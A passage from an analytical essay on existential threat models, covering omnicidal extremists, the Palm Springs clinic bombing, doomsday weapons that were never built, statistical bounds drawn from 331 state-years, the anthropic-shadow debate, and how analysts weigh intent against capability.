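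The bombing also makes one of Kallenborn and Ackerman's findings outdated. In 2023 they knew of no non-state actor that had explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism as its platform. According to Rise to Peace (2025), a counter-extremism organisation, the bomber's website listed negative utilitarianism among many beliefs, alongside radical veganism and a kind of anarchism. He is the nearest thing so far to a violent follower of the view that Smart thought too absurd to accept, although one belief among many is not quite a platform.

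Bartkus may not have acted alone. In the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park, a 32-year-old who shared Bartkus's views, had supplied him with explosive materials and stayed at his home for two weeks early in 2025. NBC Palm Springs' *New Details Emerge About Second Suspect in Palm Springs Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) reports a further allegation that Park had tried to recruit others online. Park died in federal custody that June, so the charges never went to trial. If the charges were true, two people with an ideology of universal death had found each other and cooperated. The bombing damaged a clinic and injured four people, which was far short of their aim.

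Grey Dynamics' *Efilist Bombing* rated the movement a low risk, with limited capability and no intent to commit violence. The low risk rating is probably right, but "no intent" describes only the majority of members, who do nothing. It misses the member who carried out the attack, and rating whole movements this way will keep missing such people.

### Why a group is needed

Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity out of delusion, despair or private belief. They find this less alarming than it sounds because one person acting alone would currently find it much harder to cause harm on that scale than a group would, and it is difficult to assemble a group for such a purpose.

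People join ordinary extremist groups for many reasons, including family loyalty, a love affair or a taste for excitement. Kallenborn and Ackerman assume that few of these reasons would persuade anyone to go along with destroying the world. Members would have to believe in it, so the group needs an ideology, and people design ideologies to be shared. Very few ideologies that have attracted followers call for the death of everyone, including the followers and their families.

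An invented figure shows how strong this filter could be. Suppose that one person in 100,000 sincerely wants everyone dead. That would be 80,000 people worldwide, enough to fill a large stadium. If a project needs five specialists, and each one's opinion of humanity has nothing to do with the others', then the chance that all five share the wish is

(1/100,000)⁵ = 1/10²⁵

which is zero for practical purposes. People do not form groups at random, of course. An ideology gathers those who agree, and this is why Kallenborn and Ackerman look for the danger in shared belief and worry less about how many individuals hate mankind.

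The argument's weak point is its assumption that, in most cases, everyone in the group has to want the same thing. Aum had thousands of members, most of whom knew nothing about its weapons, and a small inner circle that obeyed Asahara. A leader can tell a chemist that the work is defensive, or demand obedience without giving a reason. The chemist then adds to the group's capability without sharing the leader's intent. Such a group needs one person with the aim and enough others who do not ask questions, which is easier to arrange than getting everyone to agree on the aim. A strict hierarchy or a cult therefore removes part of the need for shared intent, although somebody who works out what the project is for still has to stay silent.

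### Other reasons why intent and capability rarely meet

Recruiting is risky for a group that needs secrecy. Each new member brings skills but may also go to the police, and someone who joins to save nature or escape loneliness may reconsider on learning that the plan is to kill almost everybody. The police had an informant who knew R.I.S.E. well enough to recall what most of the letters in its name stood for. A lone attacker avoids this risk but has no one to help.

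The people most willing to die have also tended to direct their violence at themselves or people close to them. Thirty-nine members of Heaven's Gate, an American religious group that expected a spacecraft to collect them, killed themselves in March 1997. In Uganda in 2000, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God killed 778 people after a failed prophecy led to unrest among its members. Torres found no notable group that combined the suicide of its members with the killing of everyone else. *Agential Risks* lists the Islamic State among movements that have advocated something like omnicide, yet the group's prophecies include a victorious Muslim army. A few months later, Torres judged that weapons of total destruction would interfere with the group's plans for the Middle East, and this later judgement seems better.

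The state of mind that makes someone want to destroy humanity may also conflict with the work required to do it. A project large enough to threaten humanity would take years of patience, cooperation and attention to detail, and people capable of that usually have colleagues, careers and other reasons to want the world to continue. This is at most a tendency. Torres cites research that the largest group within the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement that destroys property, consists of well-educated and technically literate men. Education does not prevent extremism, though these men's aims fell far short of human extinction.

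None of this evidence comes from a representative sample. Researchers know about groups that published manifestos, carried out attacks or were caught. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that failed attempts may be a poor guide, because a successful attempt might lack whatever made the others fail. A careful group that privately abandoned its plans, or is still working on them, would leave no record.

### What would weaken the filter

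The filter works only if causing destruction on that scale takes many people. If new technology lets one person do what used to take a team, that person no longer has to persuade anyone, and the scarcity of omnicidal ideologies stops protecting the rest of the world. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe this as deskilling, in which easier tools and training let beginners do work that once required experienced specialists. They think biotechnology is moving in this direction but report that experts disagree about how far. Some experts point to persistent technical obstacles, particularly for people working outside governments.

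They also name AI among the advances that may lower the barriers considerably. An expert colleague might refuse to help, talk the attacker out of it or call the police. An AI model could give the same help without involving a person who might object, unless its developers had trained it to refuse. The Department of Justice reported that the Palm Springs bomber, who wished for universal death, used an AI chat application in his research. He allegedly still needed a human supplier, and a car bomb comes nowhere near threatening humanity.

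Someone inside a powerful institution can get around the filter another way, because a state laboratory or military command already has people, money and equipment, and its staff can cooperate without sharing one employee's private aims. Kallenborn and Ackerman therefore recommend screening for insiders with an extreme hatred of humanity in a few critical organisations. They think safeguards against a lone insider in the American nuclear forces are fairly good, though imperfect, and may be worse elsewhere.

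An attacker might also simply obstruct other people's efforts to prevent a disaster that was already coming. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this an existential spoiler. It may take only modest skill, which makes the group filter largely irrelevant, but it can do existential harm only if such a disaster is coming and nobody has time to try again to prevent it. They also consider attackers who do not want to destroy humanity but whose violence distracts governments from larger dangers or provokes a reckless response. The end of humanity would then be a side effect that the attackers probably did not foresee.

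The filter could also fail if more people came to want the end of the world. In 2016 Torres expected climate change and the loss of species to increase the number of apocalyptic and environmental extremists, partly because apocalyptic beliefs tend to spread when societies are under severe stress. This is plausible, but it is a forecast about extremism in general. More groups like Aum would mean more people hoping to be among the survivors, but not necessarily more people who want no survivors. There are too few examples of the second kind to show a trend.

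Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". This is an informed opinion without a numerical estimate, based on rough judgments of how much motivation, capability and luck each route would require. They say that more rigorous work is needed to confirm these ratings. Their conclusion seems right for the groups on record, all of which fell very far short. It is less secure for individuals, because it relies on one person being less capable than a group, and they expect technology to narrow that gap.

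### Nihilistic violent extremism

The American authorities have since adopted a category, "nihilistic violent extremism", that seems at first to describe exactly the people Kallenborn and Ackerman had in mind. The terrorism researcher Jacob Ware told Lawfare that the term first appeared in court documents in March 2025, in the case of a young man who had murdered his parents and planned to kill President Trump. The Justice Department's definition, reproduced by Just Security, covers crimes that derive mainly from "hatred of society at large and a desire to bring about its collapse".

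On 18 November 2026, FBI deputy director Christopher Raia testified at the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Worldwide Threats to the Homeland* hearing that the bureau had more than 1,474 such cases pending, about 85 percent more than earlier in the year (IANS, *US*, 2026). The Council of the European Union (2025) had already circulated a document describing a rise in incidents in its member states.

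These figures count investigations and are hard to compare over time. An 85 percent rise to 1,474 implies a starting point of about 800, but *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), from the American counterterrorism research centre NCITE, says that in December 2025 the FBI reported more than 350 investigations connected to an online network called 764 and other nihilistic groups. The two figures probably count different things. Some of the growth may also come from agents looking harder or relabelling cases, because the category was less than two years old at the time of the hearing and the FBI had set up a special unit to investigate it.

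A larger problem is that the definition is about the collapse of society, which people can want without wanting everyone dead. Much of the FBI's work in this area concerns 764 and similar networks, which befriend children online and blackmail them into harming themselves or producing abusive images. According to IANS, the FBI cautions that some participants want sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging. A network that exists to exploit children has no obvious reason to want humanity destroyed.

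Several specialists think the category is a mistake. Just Security calls the definition too broad and says it still misses significant parts of the violence it is meant to cover. Clifford, a threat analyst, wants to retire the term, arguing among other things that it rests on a faulty definition and contradicts itself. The contradiction is that the department applies the word "nihilistic" to people who act for "political, social, or religious goals".

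The evidence on recent attackers is mixed. *Recent US perpetrators indicate shift in extremist landscape, rise in nihilistic violence* (2026), from ISD, a research organisation that tracks extremism, describes people who express contempt for humanity and want civilisation to collapse. Their goal is closer to Kaczynski's than to the Palm Springs bomber's. In December 2026 ISD linked a surge of school attacks in fifteen countries to an online community fascinated by real crimes, and it has found that such attacks often lack any political or ideological content.

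By Kallenborn and Ackerman's reasoning, people who hate everyone but share no doctrine would probably be dangerous as individuals but bad at working together on long projects. They might become a greater threat if one person could do a team's work, because they would no longer need a shared doctrine. Kallenborn and Ackerman want intelligence agencies to keep some ability to notice the few people who do seek human extinction. The FBI's category can't be used to identify those people in its present form, because it could include both the Palm Springs bomber and a teenager who blackmails children for status.

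## Whether the record shows that intent was missing

The groups and individuals who wanted everyone dead had almost no means, and the states that might have had the means are not known to have built a doomsday weapon. It is tempting to conclude that nobody able to build one wanted to, and that this is what kept the world safe. As an argument about threat models, it has five steps:

1. Doomsday weapons were feasible.
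2. The states able to build them did not.
3. They did not because they had no wish to.
4. So intent was the deciding factor.
5. So threat models should give intent more weight.

### Feasibility

Nobody has shown that a doomsday weapon would work. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of extinction risks, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. He thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and calls total extinction a very high bar even for several disasters combined. A doomsday weapon has a slightly lower bar, since it only has to kill nearly everyone, but no proposal has clearly met it. If such weapons were impossible, states' failure to build one would not be evidence of what they wanted.

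We can avoid this problem by assuming only that at least two states could have made a serious attempt at a doomsday weapon, whether or not it would have succeeded. Governments do fund weapons that may prove impossible, as the United States did with the hydrogen bomb under Truman. The absence of any known attempt therefore needs an explanation even if an attempt would have failed.

Officials may have thought a doomsday weapon could not be built and so never seriously asked whether they wanted one. This probably explains some of the silence in the record. It does not fit the best-documented case, because the officers and civilians who rejected Kahn's Doomsday Machine gave reasons that would have applied even if engineers had guaranteed that the device would work.

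### Arsenals that come close

The second premise is that the states able to build doomsday weapons did not build them. One could cite as counterexamples Perimeter and the nuclear arsenals, which Ellsberg calls a doomsday machine. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the combined nuclear stockpile at over 70,000 warheads at its peak in the 1980s, and some climate scientists think a war fought with far fewer could starve most of humanity.

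The arsenals do not meet the definition of a doomsday weapon, because their owners neither intended nor expected them to kill nearly everyone. But if the definition depends on the builders' purpose or expectation, the absence of doomsday weapons is partly just the absence of that purpose or expectation, which makes the rest of the argument partly circular. Similarly, if a burglar's tool is defined as a tool whose owner means to commit burglary, the absence of burglar's tools in a town full of crowbars is not separate evidence that the residents are honest.

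Defining a doomsday weapon as anything able to kill nearly everyone, whatever its owners intended, would remove the circularity. But whether any state has built one would then depend on the unresolved science of nuclear winter. If the severe forecasts are right, two states built one without intending to.

It seems best to narrow the premise to the claim that no state is known to have built the devices that Szilard and Kahn described. This claim is not circular, because an inspector could recognise such a device from its construction without knowing what its owners wanted. But it leaves out the most dangerous things that states did build, so an argument that starts from it can explain only why governments did not build this kind of device.

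### Reasons for not building

The third premise, that states had no wish to build such weapons, may mean that no government wanted everyone to die. That is almost certainly true but explains very little, because a government could want Kahn's machine without wanting the deaths. The premise may instead mean that no government wanted a weapon that threatened everyone, and the argument depends on this second meaning. Both superpowers intended, under some conditions, to kill an enormous number of people, and the question is why neither extended that intent to everyone.

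Historians and strategists have offered several explanations for why the weapons went unbuilt that don't mention intent. One way to test an explanation is to imagine removing the proposed obstacle while leaving the government's aims unchanged. If the government would then have built the weapon, it had the intent and the obstacle stopped it.

Cost is the easiest rival explanation to test. A government that wants a weapon but cannot afford it has the intent and lacks the capability, so cost is a real alternative to the third premise. It is not a very good explanation for the superpowers. Kahn expected budget officials to stop his machine, but his briefings suggest that the proposal would rarely have reached them. Cost may matter more for Britain or France, whose budgets were much smaller.

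Uselessness is harder to classify, because a weapon is useless only in relation to some aim. A bomb that kills its owners is no help to a government that wants to win a war and go on governing, but it would suit one that wanted everyone dead. Calling the bomb useless is therefore partly a statement about what governments wanted. But usefulness also depends on the alternatives. The superpowers could already frighten each other with ordinary hydrogen bombs, so a doomsday machine would have added little. Without those bombs, or on the losing side of Szilard's imaginary ten-year war, a government with the same aims might have found the machine attractive. If a government lacks the intent to build such a machine only because it has other weapons, it could form that intent without any change in its values.

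A government fears losing control of a doomsday machine only if it minds the machine going off by accident, so this seemingly technical objection presupposes that officials wanted people to stay alive. It does not show that they rejected the threat itself, since some of the people in Kahn's briefings might have accepted a machine that could never go off by mistake.

The nuclear taboo is the explanation that refers most directly to morality. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) defines it as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief that such use is wrong, not the fact that nobody has done it since 1945. An earlier article, *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999), argues that deterrence alone is a wrong or incomplete explanation for that non-use, and allows that luck played some part.

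The taboo on using nuclear weapons has two weaknesses as an explanation for unbuilt weapons. The first, as Tannenwald notes, is that it does not entirely forbid acquiring nuclear weapons or openly preparing to use them. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep theirs, at least until they disarm, and those states went on preparing to use them. A taboo that permits tens of thousands of hydrogen bombs does not obviously forbid building a doomsday weapon, though such a weapon would violate the moral principle behind the taboo, that killing noncombatants is wrong, more than any other weapon would.

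The other weakness of the taboo explanation is timing. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the whole world to accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get them. Tannenwald finds that only a tentative taboo had emerged before the 1960s. Szilard's bomb went unbuilt throughout the 1950s, when the taboo was at its weakest and the superpowers were most eager for new weapons, so there must have been another reason in those years.

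Whether the taboo counts as a fact about intent depends on how it works. A president who comes to find a weapon abhorrent no longer wants it, but one who would order it if he didn't fear protests still wants it and is only deterred. In Tannenwald's account, the pressure came largely from a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons, and the American government resisted it for years. Realists, who explain what states do by power and self-interest, would see little in the taboo beyond prudence. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, objects to dividing explanations into rational and moral ones, because the division hides the distinct ways in which leaders come to use or not use nuclear weapons. It also describes an impressive but contested body of evidence that moral norms constrain public attitudes less than scholars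 had thought. The taboo probably both changed what leaders wanted and deterred them, in proportions that nobody can now measure.

A state may also have tried to build a doomsday weapon without outsiders finding out, in which case there would be less to explain. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it conceivable that some states are secretly pursuing biological weapons programmes, as leading states did in the past, despite the treaty that bans them. The nuclear record also gives some reason for caution, because Perimeter and Livermore's work on Sundial both began as secrets.

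A lack of reports is strong evidence of absence only if someone would probably have reported the thing had it existed. *Missing data as data*, an article about gaps in datasets, uses the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary. If 99 percent of residents answered truthfully, burglary must be rare or absent, but if only 10 percent answered, it may be common. For doomsday weapons the coverage is uneven. A finished deterrent does little unless the enemy knows about it, so its owner would have a strong reason to announce it, whereas records of an unfinished or abandoned one could stay in a closed archive permanently. The American archives have released a great deal, including embarrassing proposals, while much less is public about China's.

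The third premise is probably true of the United States and, somewhat less certainly, of the Soviet Union. There is direct testimony that officials in both countries recoiled from weapons of this general sort: the General Advisory Committee in 1949, Kahn's audiences, and Fomin when he heard of the giant torpedo. This testimony is evidence independent of the fact that nothing was built. For the other states with hydrogen bombs, the case rests much more on the absence of evidence that they wanted such a weapon.

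Even so, the fourth step is too strong. If a man hates sailing and has no money, his dislike of sailing doesn't decide whether he buys a yacht, because he couldn't buy one even if he loved sailing. Similarly, intent was the deciding factor only if a state that wanted a doomsday weapon could have obtained one. That is the strong version of the first premise, which nobody has established. The weaker version supports only the weaker conclusion that a lack of intent best explains why neither superpower is known to have made a serious attempt.

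### What 331 quiet years can rule out

Some people will feel that if no state has built a doomsday weapon in more than seventy years, the chance that one will must be tiny. Statisticians have a simple method for checking this intuition.

The United States first tested a thermonuclear device in 1952. OSTI's *Nuclear Proliferation (1949-Present)*, a history page from the US Department of Energy, dates the first such tests by the other four states to 1955 for the Soviet Union, 1957 for Britain, 1967 for China and 1968 for France. If Russia counts as continuing the Soviet Union, the number of years that these states have had the technology up to 2026 is

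74 + 71 + 69 + 59 + 58 = 331 state-years

where a state-year is one state for one year. (North Korea said in 2017 that it had tested a hydrogen bomb. Including it would add nine years and change little.)

Now treat each state-year as a trial in which the state builds a doomsday weapon with probability *r*. The chance of seeing no event in 331 trials is (1 − *r*)³³¹. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5 percent and solve:

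(1 − *r*)³³¹ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/331 ≈ 0.9%

By the rule of three, if no events occur in *n* trials, the rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence. Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that have not appeared in a drug trial. If the rate were above 0.9 percent a year, a record with as few events as the real one would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring.

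Even a rate of 0.9 percent is alarming when several states run the risk for a long time. The table compares it with lower rates.

| Yearly chance per state | Chance of no event in 331 state-years | Chance of at least one event if five states continue for a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 5% | 99% |
| 0.3% | 37% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 72% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 5% |

The record therefore fits both a future in which somebody almost certainly builds a doomsday weapon and one in which almost certainly nobody does. The figure of 0.9 percent is only an upper bound. The record is good evidence against higher rates, but the true rate could be anywhere below 0.9 percent, including zero.

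An estimate requires an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. A formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treats every rate from zero to 100 percent as equally likely at the start, and it gives 1/333, or about 0.3 percent a year. That starting assumption is absurd here, because it implies that before 1952 an analyst should have given an average state an even chance of building a doomsday weapon in any given year. An analyst who starts from what governments are like will get a much lower figure, and most of the reassurance will come from that knowledge rather than from the 331 years.

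The calculation also treats state-years as independent, which they are not. A government that had no interest in a doomsday weapon in 1970 was unlikely to develop one in 1971, so the second year adds less evidence than the first. States also watch each other, so one programme might well have led to another. In the extreme case, where each state decides once and never reconsiders, there would be only five trials. Five refusals are compatible with a chance of up to about 45 percent that the next state would decide to develop the weapon. Because governments change and crises force them to reconsider, the effective number of trials lies somewhere between five and 331.

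Secret programmes weaken the bound further. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical trials, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked before relying on a finding of no events. If outsiders would have learned of only half of all doomsday weapons, the 331 state-years count as about 165 and the bound doubles to 1.8 percent.

Finally, *r* is the chance that a state tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds, so the record limits only the product of intent and capability. If one attempt in ten produced a working weapon, a rate of 0.9 percent for finished weapons would fit with each state trying in 9 percent of years. Nobody believes that states try so often, but that is because of what historians know about those governments, since the count of finished weapons alone could not rule it out.

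Many of the risks that worry researchers are too small to show up in a record of this length. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic causes human extinction in the coming century, a figure that critics consider too high. Spread evenly, that is about 0.03 percent a year. At that rate, humanity would have a better than 97 percent chance of surviving the 74 years since 1952, so its survival is hardly any evidence against a risk of that size.

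### Would anyone be here to notice?

Another objection to counting quiet years is that if somebody had used a working doomsday weapon, few people, if any, would be left to count. Survivors will always find that the worst has not happened yet, even if they have been extremely lucky. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on past frequencies are therefore systematically too low for catastrophes that destroy observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could look back on. The paper is about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but its reasoning would extend to weapons.

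Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already set out a simple model. Suppose that in some stretch of the past there was a chance *P* of an enormous volcanic eruption, and that humanity would have survived it with probability *Q*. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the eruption happened, given that people exist now, is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. The real chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival falls to zero. On this view, a record in which no doomsday weapon was used would be worthless as evidence, because survivors would have the same record at any level of danger.

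Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this is a mistake. The figure of 5.5 compares a known chance with the frequency that survivors should expect to find in their past, but an analyst knows the frequency and wants to work out the chance.

Thomas imagines Jack, who lives in the *n*th generation on Earth. Before each generation there is a chance *p* of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability *q*. Jack knows *q* and finds *k* eruptions in the geological record. For any value of *p*, the probability of exactly that history is proportional to

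*p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *q*ᵏ

The last factor, the chance of surviving all *k* eruptions, does not contain *p*, so it does not affect which value of *p* is best supported. That value is *k*/*n*, the observed frequency. With one eruption in eleven generations, for example, the history Jack sees is about seventy times as likely if *p* is 1 in 11 as it is if *p* is 1 in 2. He can estimate *p* from this history in the same way that he could judge a coin by tossing it many times.

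Thomas argues that the case for the shadow neglects a base rate. Life's long survival is itself strong evidence that eruptions are rare. Once Jack takes that survival for granted, he should estimate that eruptions are more frequent than he observes. These two effects cancel out. As Thomas reads them, Ćirković and his colleagues accounted for only the second.

The intuition behind the shadow comes from cases such as a study of ten centenarians who all eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but that is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose them for being centenarians. In Thomas's variation, the researcher picks ten young people at random and all ten live to a hundred, which would be very good evidence for the diet. To decide which version is closer to Jack's situation, Thomas adds Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth.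 Jill can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything relevant that Jill knows, and Thomas sees no reason why also knowing that he is Jack should change his estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum essay, makes a similar point about a planet where past catastrophes would have changed the colour of the sky. If people there already know the historical record, seeing a blue sky tells them nothing more about the danger.

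Thomas admits that his conclusion depends on a disputed philosophical assumption, that people who know the chance of something should normally set their confidence to match it. Some philosophers start instead from a thinker who doesn't yet know which person in the world he is. When he finds out, the odds can shift towards worlds with fewer people, which tend to be worlds that end early. Thomas replies that we shouldn't need a theory of how each coin toss affects the size of the population to reason about coins in the ordinary way. That seems right, and even if it is wrong, the doubt would apply to a great many everyday estimates as well as to estimates of doomsday.

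The dispute matters less for unbuilt weapons than it seems to, because the shadow could hide only weapons that somebody used or that went off by accident. A state could build a doomsday weapon and keep it for decades, and people would still be alive to observe it. If such a weapon had a 1 percent chance of going off each year, it would have about a 74 percent chance of lasting thirty years without going off. So even someone who rejects Thomas's argument can count the absence of built weapons as evidence, unless nearly every such weapon would go off soon after it was completed.

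### From five states to everyone else

The fifth step, which extends the conclusion about these states to threat models in general, is the weakest part of the argument. The five governments all had populations to protect and a strong interest in their own survival, so they poorly represent the range of actors a threat model may need to cover.

In an *Aeon* essay quoted by Mind Matters (2021), Nick Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe argue that for any destructive act, however self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it out of hatred, delusion or revenge, or as part of an extortion plot. They call this fraction the "apocalyptic residual" and conclude that any tool that made mass destruction easy enough would almost certainly devastate civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom gives the example of biological tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions.

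The record of five states is too small to show whether intent was missing. Suppose that one actor in 10,000 would use a doomsday weapon if it had one. The chance that none of five actors is willing is then 99.95 percent. At the same rate, if a million people had the weapon, about a hundred would be willing to use it, and the chance that none would be is practically zero.

Bostrom and van der Merwe's conclusion depends on the tool being so easy to use that nobody needs a team. The objection to the fifth step holds even without such a tool, because it depends only on restraint among governments being weak evidence of restraint among other actors. The existence of people who have openly wished for the end of humanity is enough to show that.

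A supporter of the argument could answer that the residual is a claim about intent, so threat models need to study intent more closely. That is fair, but the fifth step concludes that they should give intent more weight, which means treating it as a better guide to danger than capability. To establish that from history, an analyst would have to compare capable actors who wanted everyone dead with equally capable actors who did not. No actor is known to have had both the wish and the means, so nobody can make the comparison.

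## Why threat analysts often put capability first

One can argue from the unbuilt weapons that threat modellers should give intent more weight. Intelligence services have tended instead to count a rival's weapons first and infer its intent from the count. The usual formula multiplies intent by capability, which gives neither priority, so it doesn't easily express either approach.

### What weighting a factor can mean

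Suppose a group has a 10 percent chance of attempting an attack this year and a 50 percent chance of succeeding if it tries. The threat, meaning the chance of a successful attack, is 5 percent. Halving either figure reduces it to 2.5 percent. An analyst who doubles the intent figure to mark its importance doubles every group's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Squaring intent can change the ranking, but it gives this group a score of 0.5 percent, which is no longer the chance of a successful attack.

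An analyst can still decide which factor deserves more work by considering how easily outsiders can observe each one, how fast it changes, how uncertain it is and whether anybody can influence it. These considerations may conflict. Suppose a government's chance of succeeding with some weapon, if it tried, lies between 20 and 80 percent, and its chance of trying lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. The chance that it tries and succeeds is the product of the two, which is uncertain by a factor of 4,000. Learning the exact capability would reduce that factor to 1,000, whereas learning the exact intent would reduce it to four. Intent is therefore much more valuable to know in this case, but it may also be impossible to find out.

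### Hidden intentions and slow weapons

A government's intentions exist in the minds of a few people who often have good reasons to conceal them. Its armed forces are harder to hide. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, cited in Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), points out that armies and missile forces are based in identifiable garrisons, exercise from time to time and usually come in large numbers.

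Intentions can also change faster than weapons. Under the Shah, Iran was an American ally and spent years building an air force that included American F-14 fighters. Within months of the 1979 revolution, those aircraft belonged to a government that was holding American diplomats hostage. A defence planner whose own projects take a decade therefore has reason to prepare for what a neighbour could do, even if the neighbour is friendly today.

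Realists turn this into a general rule. Defense Priorities (2024), an American think tank, argues that states cannot rely on goodwill alone and must have the power to defend themselves, because no world government protects them from each other and they can never be certain of one another's intentions. In John Mearsheimer's stricter version of realism, states must "assume the worst" about their adversaries' intentions.

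The Soviet biological weapons programme seems to support the realists, because the Soviet signature on a treaty banning such weapons was misleading evidence of intent. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as civilian. Western governments had suspicions but knew little about the programme's scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

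However, analysts trying to measure Soviet capability also missed most of the programme. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, at sites that could pass for ordinary research institutes and factories. Capability is easy to observe when it consists of missile silos, but much harder to observe when the same buildings and skills have peaceful uses. The treaty also had no system of inspections, so a state that meant to cheat risked little by signing it. The case is a good reason to distrust promises that carry so little risk, but not to ignore all evidence about intent.

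Assuming the worst can also do harm. Some former participants in the Soviet biological weapons programme have said they believed the Americans were cheating too, although President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. If they were sincere, worst-case reasoning in Moscow helped sustain the programme that Western planners feared.

### Friends, enemies and warheads

After 1945, the richest countries allied with the United States, which was stronger than the Soviet Union. *Testing theories of alliance formation* (Walt, 1988), a study of alliances in south-west Asia, puts the American share of world output in 1950 at about 40 percent and the Soviet share at 13.5 percent in a footnote. By the late 1980s, the American alliance had more than three times the output of the Soviet one. If governments judged threats by capability alone, most of them should have joined forces against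 the United States.

Stephen Walt's explanation, which he calls balance-of-threat theory, is that states form alliances against whichever state threatens them most. He takes threat to depend on a state's overall power, how near it is, how well its forces are suited to attack and how aggressive its intentions appear. The Soviet Union was weaker than the United States but much closer to Western Europe and Japan, and it looked more likely to attack them. In an interview, Fletcher Security Review's *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), Walt adds Finland and Sweden, which gave up their neutrality to join NATO. Russia is not stronger than the Soviet Union was, he says, but it now appears more dangerous and more willing to take risks. (He also admits that he is probably not the most objective judge of his own theory.)

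Three of Walt's four elements are about what a state can do, so his theory corrects capability-first analysis without reversing it. *Constructing International Politics* (Wendt, 1995) goes further. Alexander Wendt is a constructivist, who thinks shared understandings shape what states want and what their weapons mean to others. He argues, for example, that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are friends and the North Koreans are not. He wrote this eleven years before North Korea's first nuclear test. If perceived threat were the number of warheads multiplied by perceived intent, the United States would have to rate North Korean intent at more than a hundred times the British level.

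That figure shouldn't be taken literally, since the first few warheads matter far more than the next few hundred. But the example shows that capability-first analysts have usually made a judgement about intent before they start counting weapons. Nobody in Washington calculates how many American cities the Royal Navy could destroy, because some evidence about intent is as public as evidence about capability. Britain has been an ally for generations, and its submarines carry missiles from a pool that it shares with the US Navy.

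Wendt also argues that uncertainty alone doesn't justify fear. He writes that he cannot be certain he will be safe walking to class, but "Possibility is not probability." This is right about ordinary threats but less reassuring about a doomsday weapon, where even a very small probability can matter. His argument also includes no method for estimating that probability.

Walt and Wendt, like Singer in 1958, explain what governments find threatening. Governments can misjudge threats, and their choice of allies does not prove that they judged their enemies correctly.

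### How leaders and intelligence services judge

Yarhi-Milo examined which evidence governments actually use, drawing on interviews with former officials and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. The three cases were British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and during Ronald Reagan's second term.

Political leaders and intelligence services used different evidence to judge intentions. Leaders trusted their own impressions, especially from meeting the other side, and noted tone of voice, mannerisms and mood. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances, though Hitler gave up nothing by making them. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped to change his mind about Soviet intentions. Leaders also tended to see what they expected. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's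 defence secretary, still believed that the Soviet Union was expansionist despite Gorbachev's major concessions. Even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, thought the Soviet Union was merely opportunistic.

Intelligence services mostly counted weapons. Yarhi-Milo argues that this is partly for bureaucratic reasons, because they spend most of their effort tracking an adversary's forces and use that expertise when asked about intentions. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. They had repeatedly inferred from such estimates that Germany was unlikely to risk a war with Britain until it was ready. The two countries were at war in September 1939. Chamberlain's method had failed too, so the episode favours neither approach. Yarhi-Milo does not assess whose judgements were more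 accurate in general, which matters most for choosing between the two methods.

American analysts also made assumptions about Soviet intentions when they estimated future Soviet capabilities, then used those estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions. Yarhi-Milo calls this tautological. When a capability estimate already assumes hostility, multiplying it by intent, as the formula does, counts the hostility twice.

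### When thousands have the means

So far the actors have been a few governments, which analysts can study one at a time, but the problem changes when many actors have the means.

Suppose five governments own a doomsday weapon and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in any year. The chance that at least one uses it within a century is about 5 percent. If ten thousand actors had the weapon instead, and each were a hundred times less likely to use it, that chance would be about 63 percent. There would be 2,000 times as many actors, so the expected number of uses would rise twentyfold, from 0.05 to 1.

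| Actors with the weapon | Yearly chance that each uses it | Chance of at least one use in a century |
|---|---|---|
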